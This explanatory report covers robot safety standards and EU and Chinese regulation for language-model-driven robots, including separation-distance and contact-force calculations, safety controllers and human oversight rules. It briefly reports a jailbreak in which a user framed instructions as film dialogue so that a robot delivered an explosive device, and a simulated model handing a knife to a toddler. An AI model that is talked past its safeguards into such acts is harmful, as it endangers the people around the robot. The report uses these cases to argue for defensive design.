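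The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 remains in force while a committee revises it. Public comment in Germany on the latest draft closes on 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026). The testing company Intertek (2025) reports long arguments over wording, including whether to write "tolerable risk" or "adequate risk reduction". The current edition doesn't cover damage to property, so a ruined microwave would not count as harm, but a fire that could burn someone would.

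### Why "collaborative" describes the application

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that install them. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both as harmonised standards, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A company that follows them can now presume it meets the EU safety requirements they cover.

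Neither part of ISO 10218 uses the term "collaborative robot". The introduction to Part 2, reproduced in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), explains that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, its tool, the objects it handles and its task program. The same arm might be harmless when passing someone a sponge but dangerous when passing them a sheet of glass, so a safety label on the arm alone could mislead.

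This definition creates a problem for robots driven by language models. An integrator usually assesses a task program and a set of objects that seldom change. A language model may write a new plan for every instruction and choose objects that the integrator did not consider. On a natural reading of the standard, some of these plans would be new applications. The integrator could assess the worst case, meaning the heaviest object, sharpest tool and longest reach that the robot will be allowed. The software would then have to keep the model's plans within those limits.

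Most of the material on collaboration comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. It had four techniques, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists. The contents of the 2025 text keep three of them under collaborative applications:

- Hand-guided control, in which a person leads the arm by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches.
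- Power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to exceed set limits.

The fourth technique was a monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while someone is in its space and the control system checks that it does not move. The 2025 edition keeps this technique but calls it "monitored standstill" and lists it among the general safety functions.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts clause by clause. The formulas for separation distance are now binding. The contact limits remain in an informative annex, which offers guidance, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

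The new edition also spells out many more safety functions. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 in Part 1, compared with just a few in 2011. The contents list in ISO (2025) includes limits on speed, stopping time and distance, and the space the arm can enter, as well as an interlock that prevents an unintended restart. Many of these were already common practice, but a buyer can now check for each one by name.

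### How far away a moving robot must stay

Speed and separation monitoring works by keeping enough distance for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The calculation adds up everything that could close the gap in the meantime. In the notation of *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), v_h is the person's speed, T_r is the system's reaction time, a_s is the robot's deceleration and C is a safety margin. If v is the robot's speed towards the person, that paper's speed limit rearranges to:

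separation distance = v_h × (T_r + v/a_s) + v × T_r + v²/(2a_s) + C

The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The second is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A margin of 0.2 metres allows for sensor errors and an outstretched hand, though a real installation may need a larger margin.

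| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 0.96 m | 0.56 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.51 m | 0.87 m |

The person's own walking accounts for most of the distance. The safety controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest arm speed it can allow at the current distance. When the person is 1 metre away, that speed is 0.61 metres per second. At 0.36 metres or less, the arm has to stand still.

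The formula does not take the robot's plan into account. If the planner sends the arm across the counter for the metal bowl while someone is standing there, the arm slows or stops just as it would for the plastic one. This protection works only if the sensors detect the person and the person moves no faster than the formula assumes. A running child could reach the arm before it stopped.

A language model is too slow for this job. The planner that Eze and Crick tested took about 3.4 seconds per call without checking. By the same calculation, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that had to wait that long before braking would need to stay 10.1 metres away from people.

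Good brakes matter nearly as much. *Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026), a safety analysis of an AI-driven mobile robot, sets a limit of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. Under the assumptions above, a robot following only those two limits could be moving at 1 metre per second when a person is 1.2 metres away, which is too close. If it braked at 5 metres per second squared, it would need only 0.88 metres of separation, and the same limit would be enough. The analysis also requires the robot to stay further away than its braking distance, but that distance doesn't account for the person moving towards the robot.

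Cautious assumptions make the robot stop when it doesn't need to. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute many needless stops to the assumption that people walk at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how small the gap between robot and person will become during a worst-case stop. Of the two versions they compared, the one that adjusted the robot's speed and restricted its detours strayed 63% less from the planned path on average.

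### How fast a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting allows contact, so the designer has to work out a speed at which contact is acceptable. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this limit step by step. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the soft tissue. As the robot pushes into the tissue, it slows down and the body part speeds up until both move together. At that moment the spring is at its most compressed, and the energy it has absorbed is:

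½ × (m_R × m_H)/(m_R + m_H) × v²

where v is the robot's speed relative to the person just before contact. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k). Setting the two equal, with F as the largest allowed force, gives the speed limit:

maximum speed = (F/√k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Suppose the arm hits the back of a hand. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the ISO/TS 15066 values for the hand as a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that. The specification lets designers estimate the robot's effective mass by adding its load to half the mass of its moving parts. If the moving parts weigh 18 kilograms and the load weighs 1 kilogram, the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms. We can assume an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms for the hand.

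If the hand is free to move away, the speed limit is 1.36 metres per second. If it is trapped against the counter, it cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite and using the lower force limit. This reduces the speed limit to 0.16 metres per second.

The layout of the workspace can therefore matter more than the robot. A designer who removes the places where a hand could get trapped may be able to run the same arm several times faster. A low speed alone does not guarantee safety. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the standard, in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. At that speed, the model above gives a force of 217 newtons on a trapped hand. This is within the limit for the first half second but well above the limit after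 that, so the arm would have to back off quickly.

The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured when pressure on 29 parts of the body began to hurt in 100 healthy adults. Annex M of the 2025 standard keeps the values unchanged. Because pain usually starts before injury, the limits include some safety margin. The tests used slow, steady pressure, but the specification allows at least twice as much force for brief impacts, based on other research. The limits may be too high for children or frail people, who were not in the study.

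The estimate of the robot's mass is also crude, because the robot's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues point out that this estimate makes the robot needlessly slow in some postures and dangerously fast in others.

Like the separation distance, the contact limit applies to every plan, but the correct limit also depends on what the planner has the robot pick up. A 5-kilogram load would lower the limit for a trapped hand from 0.16 to 0.14 metres per second. A sharp object lowers the limit far more, because it concentrates the force. According to Zanella and colleagues, the tabulated forces assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and the allowed speed shrinks in proportion to the area. For a point of one square millimetre, the limit for a hand that is free to move would be about 1.4 centimetres per second. That may still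 be too fast for a knife, because the model covers pressing but not cutting.

### How reliable a safety function must be

A speed limit doesn't protect people if the circuit that enforces it fails, so ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from PL a (the lowest) to PL e (the highest). Each level limits how often, averaged over time, the function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. A scanner that stops detecting people is one example.

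The required level depends on how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 10218 has default levels for common functions, and IBF Solutions lists several of them. A designer can choose a different level but must justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
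| PL b | Fewer than 10 per million hours | Most safety functions of Class I robots |
| PL c | Fewer than 3 per million hours | Emergency stop |
| PL d | Fewer than 1 per million hours | Protective stop, reduced speed |

Class I is a new category for small, weak robots. Hartmann and colleagues give its limits as a moving arm mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. All other industrial robots are in Class II.

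The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop, which sensors trigger automatically. This is probably because the emergency stop is a backup that works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button.

Engineers can rate the reliability of a relay or a scanner because they know roughly how often its parts wear out. They can also install two channels that check each other, so that if one fails, the other stops the robot. A language model is harder to rate because its dangerous errors come less from broken parts than from unusual inputs, and nobody has a list of the inputs that cause them. A second copy of the same model may make the same mistake, so agreement between the two proves little. Errors are also hard to spot in the output, since a wrong description of a bowl can look just like a right one.

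The other option is to measure the failure rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that a model has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company would need about three million hours of operation without one. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days. An update to the model could change its behaviour, so the company would have to start again or argue that the old results still applied.

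A human reviewer would also fall far short. Suppose a robot proposes something dangerous once every 100 hours and the reviewer catches 90% of these proposals. One dangerous proposal would get through every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the rate PL d allows. The comparison is rough, because performance levels apply to control systems and not to people, but it helps explain why industrial safety does not rely on someone paying attention.

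### A separate safety controller

Usually, the model proposes actions and a separate safety controller can restrict them. For example, when an arm hands parts to a worker at a bench, other software chooses the part and moves the arm, while the safety controller uses its own sensors to measure the arm's position and speed and how close the worker is. The safety controller doesn't receive the plan or need it.

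The arm can work at full speed when nobody is near. As a worker approaches, the controller lowers the speed limit based on the distance between them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that switch to contact limits once the person is close, so that the arm can keep working slowly instead of stopping. If the arm exceeds a limit or starts to leave its permitted space, the controller stops it, and the restart interlock keeps it from restarting by itself.

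Safety functions must be separate enough from the AI that they don't fail together. *Runtime Safety Engineering* analyses a mobile robot whose simple proximity check runs in the same navigation controller as the AI perception and the path planner, so a single fault might disable all three. The model must also be unable to change the safety limits. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, including checksums that reveal whether a setting has changed. It also requires integrators to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

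This design needs very little human attention while the robot is working, apart from restarting it after a stop. Most of the work comes before the robot goes into operation. Part 2 now requires integrators to consider 22 kinds of task in their risk assessment, up from 10, ranging from installation to disposal. They also need special equipment to measure contact forces. Hartmann and colleagues expect engineering costs to rise even for simple applications. These costs are easier to justify for a robot that will work at the same bench for years than for one that often gets a new job.

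### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can stay within every limit on speed, force and space and still hurt someone. The next table gives four examples, each with a fixed measure that would help if the designer had anticipated the hazard.

| Hazard | Why the safety controller allows it | Possible fixed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object: a metal bowl goes in the microwave | The arm moves slowly and touches nobody | Keep metal bowls out of the robot's reach |
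| Hot liquid: the robot pours tea over a hand | The arm itself never makes contact | Use cups with lids that prevent spills |
| Sharp tool: the robot hands over a knife blade first | Its force is below a limit meant for blunt surfaces | Store knives in a locked drawer |
| Delayed harm: a patient gets the wrong tablet | The harm starts after the robot has left | Use a dispenser that releases only the prescribed tablet |

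An integrator in a factory can often take such measures because the integrator knows the objects and the program. ISO 10218-2 also excludes some of the worst cases from its scope, including loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and molten metal. A robot that takes any instruction in ordinary language could encounter a hazard that nobody has listed.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, in which a conventional robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but the safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying.

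The EHS Today article nevertheless argues that AI should never be responsible for safety. Nobody fully understands how a model will behave in unusual situations, which is when people most need protection. A chatbot that invents a fact causes inconvenience, but a similar error in a 1,400-kilogram warehouse vehicle could kill someone. The system that stops the vehicle should therefore follow rules that engineers can verify, and it should work even when the navigation software is wrong. For hazards like the bear repellent, the article recommends a risk assessment of each site before the robot arrives.

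This argument is convincing for stopping and separation. A distance sensor with a fixed rule does the job faster than a language model, and engineers can rate its reliability. The argument is weaker when it relies on the site assessment to deal with hazards like the bear repellent. An assessor could have listed aerosol cans as a hazard, but a large warehouse may stock millions of products and add more every day. A model that reads labels might recognise a dangerous product that nobody had listed.

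GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises a *Science Robotics* paper by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, who take this view further. They argue that a robot has to judge when its surroundings make an ordinary action dangerous. A robot arm may move in nearly the same way whether it is pouring hot water into a mug or onto someone's hand. Fixed limits were often enough when engineers could foresee most risks, but a robot that accepts open instructions also needs to understand what it is doing. The researchers propose written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages and training data about safe and unsafe actions.

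Their own evidence shows that relying on that understanding is risky. In one test, a user got past a chatbot's safeguards by presenting the instructions as film dialogue, and the robot it controlled delivered an explosive device. The wording of a prompt has no effect on a distance sensor. Models also miss hazards when no one is trying to trick them. In a simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler.

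The two positions are compatible if the model can add restrictions but never remove them. It could refuse to lift an aerosol can, carry a hot drink more slowly than the controller's speed limit, or ask a person before picking up a knife. If it failed to recognise a hazard, the fixed limits on speed, force and space would still apply. To stop the robot, the model should use the new "normal stop" function, which IBF Solutions describes as stopping without accidentally dropping the load.

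This arrangement still leaves hazards of meaning without a protection that anyone can rate. In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins proposes a single safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, covering both conventional safety engineering and the AI. A company would then at least have to state how much of its argument depends on the model recognising a danger. If the whole argument depends on this and the harm could be serious, the designer should first try to remove the object or the task. If the robot still has to handle the object, a person should check both a camera image and the written plan before approving that step.

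## Standards and laws for home robots, humanoids and learned control

The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, does not cover household robots, and it leaves the risks of a robot that moves around to other standards. A humanoid doing laundry at home falls outside it for both reasons. Other standards and laws cover some of these robots, but several of those rules are still drafts or do not apply yet. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

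### Service robots

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots outside factories. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. It treats a wrong decision by the robot as a hazard in its own right. Designers can reduce this hazard by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm from wrong ones. For a robot that might put a metal bowl in a microwave, that could mean better recognition of metal, or a microwave that won't start with metal inside. The standard sets no success rate for such decisions.

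BSI says the revised edition has a wider scope because the market has since split into many types of robot, each with its own hazards. According to ISO, the final draft covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical applications. A robot that delivers room service in a hotel would therefore come under the same standard as one that clears a kitchen at home.

The draft revision of ISO 13482 reached the approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to *ISO/FDIS 13482* (2025), a page from Albania's standards body, DPS. It was still at that stage in June 2026, although the vote normally takes about two months. The 2014 edition stays current until ISO publishes the new one.

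ISO also has a working draft, ISO 25874, on safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. It excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it would fill gaps between the two standards.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power at once. In a category 1 stop, it comes to a controlled halt and then loses power. In a category 2 stop, it halts but keeps its power. Cutting the power is usually safe for an industrial arm, because its brakes lock and hold it in place. A humanoid on two legs falls when its power is cut, because it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright.

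A rough calculation shows how dangerous this could be. Suppose the humanoid is a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall that is leaning by 5 degrees when its motors lose power. It takes about 1.2 seconds to fall, and its top hits the floor at:

speed = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) = 7.1 metres per second

A real humanoid would fold at the knees and hips, which would probably slow its head. But the speed limit for an arm hitting a free hand was 1.36 metres per second in the earlier example, and a whole humanoid is much heavier than an arm. Keeping a safe distance is also harder, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.9 metres during the fall. Someone walking towards the robot would have to be at least 3.6 metres away when the power goes off, which is longer than many kitchens.

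A humanoid could crouch or sit down before it loses power. But it would need power, working joints and balance software for another second or two, possibly when one of them is already failing. This complicates the usual design for robot arms, in which a separate safety controller can overrule the AI by stopping the arm, because a stopped arm is safe. Many humanoids balance using software trained by reinforcement learning, so the safety controller may need a learned component to stop the robot safely.

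ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. It covers robots with any number of legs or wheels that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". BSI says the new standard should fill a gap, because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. Companies were already using these robots when work on the new standard began.

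The draft standard will not cover homes, for which ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely controlled by a person, such as a humanoid under direct teleoperation, even though that robot would fall just as hard. Like ISO 10218, it excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids. A planned second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. In June 2026 the first part was a committee draft, an early stage that normally comes before a public draft, so its requirements could still change.

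### Learned components in safety functions

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024. As a technical report, it describes methods but contains no requirements, so a company cannot certify a robot against it. It sorts uses of AI by how closely they are connected to a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is part of the safety function. | A model detects people and triggers the protective stop. |
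| B | It helps engineers develop the safety function but does not run in it. | A model writes code for the safety controller. |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. | A planner often sends the arm towards people, so the protective stop has to work more often. |
| D | It is outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it. | A model chats with the user and cannot move the robot. |

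A robot's planner would usually be at level C. Even if it cannot switch off the protective stop, a worse planner makes the stop necessary more often, so there are more occasions when it could fail and leave someone unprotected.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and engineers can identify which ones would be enough. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. Large language models would probably be in Class III today, because nobody can list the inputs that cause their dangerous errors. This is a good reason to keep them out of level A.

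A designer who does put AI near a safety function should add other protections. The report describes conventional software that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits, simpler backup systems that can take over, and redundant components built in different ways. A backup for an arm can simply stop it, but a humanoid's backup has a harder job because it still has to keep the robot from falling on someone.

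The committees responsible for the report have also been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. An amendment in July 2026 changed the regulation's rules on AI but not that date.

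The regulation may not apply to every home robot. It exempts household appliances for domestic use if the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, but has no such exemption for warehouse robots. A robot vacuum cleaner easily qualifies as exempt, but a manufacturer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a humanoid that cooks, carries laundry and answers the door is a household appliance.

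For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation describes a supervisor who monitors the machine remotely but not continuously. Where such supervision is relevant, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alerts about dangerous situations. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine is working, and may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. This combines supervised autonomy with help on request. Limiting the supervisor's powers is sensible because novices and even familiar operators often made things worse when they steered a robot.

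The regulation also has rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which change through learning. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers can define a home robot's movement space fairly easily, but it is much harder to define the task of a robot that accepts any instruction in ordinary language, and a definition as broad as "housework" would exclude almost nothing.

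If a self-evolving component based on machine learning performs a safety function, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. The wording leaves room for argument over whether this rule covers a model that a company trains once and freezes, since its behaviour no longer evolves after sale.

European Union rules on modifying machines also fit software updates poorly. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An update that the manufacturer planned does not meet this definition, even if it makes the planner more likely to choose the metal bowl. The definition suits machines whose hazards come from their moving parts better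 than machines whose hazards also come from their decisions.

Until harmonised standards exist for the new rules, companies must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). To avoid liability, they must also take account of the state of science and technology. Documents such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 are therefore relevant even though nobody has to follow them.

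### When a robot counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the relevant product law requires an independent assessment.

The Machinery Regulation's requirement for independent assessment depends on whether AI performs a safety function. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment from July 2026, AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended only for automation, convenience or helping the user does not. Selecting a bowl is automation, so the planner in a kitchen robot usually has no safety function, however dangerous its mistakes. A model that detects a child and stops the arm does have one.

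This distinction may discourage useful protections. Suppose a manufacturer trains the planner to refuse to lift aerosol cans. The planner may need an independent assessment if the manufacturer describes this as a safety function, but may avoid one if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience. The rule makes more sense if the manufacturer is not allowed to count the planner's good judgement as a protection in its risk assessment, because the other protections would then have to be sufficient on their own.

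A home robot that counts as a household appliance would usually come under the law on radio equipment, because it connects to the internet. That law generally lets manufacturers assess their own products, so the planner would probably not be high-risk by that route either. A robot can still come under the rules because of how it is used, for example if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment or if its software infers people's emotions from their faces or voices.

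The amendment also means that the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, says manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
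| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other products, and the latest date for the equivalent machinery requirements |

The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the German occupational safety commission KAN.

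Product models still directly covered by the AI Act can generally stay on sale without meeting the new rules if they were on the market before the deadline and their design does not change significantly. A company that regularly replaces its robot's language model could lose this exemption sooner than one that sells the same machine for years.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

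- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or press a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement for a safe state matters for humanoids because an emergency stop that cuts the power could make one fall onto a child. It matters less when a bowl is already in a running microwave, because stopping the robot's arm does not stop the microwave.

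The second item is a warning about automation bias. Including it is better than assuming that people review carefully, but it may not help them catch many more errors. Urging people to pay attention had no effect in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, and a general warning would not have shown reviewers why the currency plan was flawed.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Union did not include this duty among the provisions it told the Commission to carry over to machinery, which cover system design and some duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Other workplace safety laws still require training, but a robot could have a well-designed oversight screen without any AI-specific rule about who uses it. The gap is wider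 at home, because the Act's duties on users do not apply to personal, non-professional use, so the only supervisor may be an owner who needs no training.

### China's planned rules on consent

China is considering a requirement for user approval that the EU rules lack. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the standard would require users to actively confirm intimate physical contact, give them a single control to switch off the robot's emotional mode, and require their informed consent before the robot handles their data.

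For a robot that helps someone wash, the first rule would amount to step approval for touching the person. It would protect the person's choice about being touched, which limits on force or speed cannot do. The drafters will have to decide how often the robot should ask, since confirming every touch during a wash would be tiresome. They will also have to decide who answers on behalf of a small child or someone with dementia.

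The ministry is seeking comments on the plan to write this standard, so the requirements could still change. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that comments are open from 3 to 9 December and that this is one of nine planned mandatory standards, which also cover electrical and mechanical safety. Two days before the proposal, China's science ministry issued guidelines for robot research that call for robots to be safe and controllable, with human oversight (People's Daily Online, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026).

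### Stopping, understanding and approving

The texts agree much more about stopping a robot than about approving what it does.

| Text | Can a person stop it? | Can a person understand it? | Must a person approve its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Yes | Through instructions and warnings | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, including remotely where supervision is relevant | Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it plans to do and why | No |
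| Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes, in a safe state | Yes, including its limits and its output | No, but a person must be able to override it |
| China's planned ethics standard | The user can switch off the emotional mode | The robot must keep indicating that it is a robot | Yes, for intimate contact |

ISO 25785-1 is too early a draft to compare, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 places no duties on anyone.

None of the texts requires a person to approve a robot's ordinary plans or steps. A manufacturer could therefore choose plan approval, help on request or supervised autonomy, provided that the remaining risk is acceptable and people have the required means to intervene. This flexibility is reasonable because no single level of autonomy did best in the experiments. But the right to stop a robot helps little when the robot makes an error without signalling it, because the person has to notice the error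 first.

The Machinery Regulation's rule on communicating plans could help more. A robot that announces "I am putting the metal bowl in the microwave" gives its owner a chance to object. But announcements have the same weakness as plan approval, because if the planner misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, the robot will announce a plastic bowl.

### Missing numbers

A protective stop has a default reliability target, but human supervision does not. None of these standards or laws sets an acceptable help rate, a minimum catch rate, a maximum wait for an answer, a limit on how long someone may watch without a break, or a number of robots per supervisor.

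Lawmakers can set such numbers. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That rule suits a single kind of decision, but one number for all robots would work badly because a driverless taxi that only occasionally asks for advice needs far less attention than a robot that handles hot pans.

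Regulators could instead require each manufacturer to state how many robots one person can supervise, and to support the figure with tests that use planted errors and realistic shifts. The manufacturer would also report how often the robot asks for help and what it does when nobody answers. The AI Act already makes providers of high-risk systems declare their accuracy in the instructions for use, so a similar duty for human supervision would not be a large change. The Commission could include it in the machinery requirements due by August 2028.
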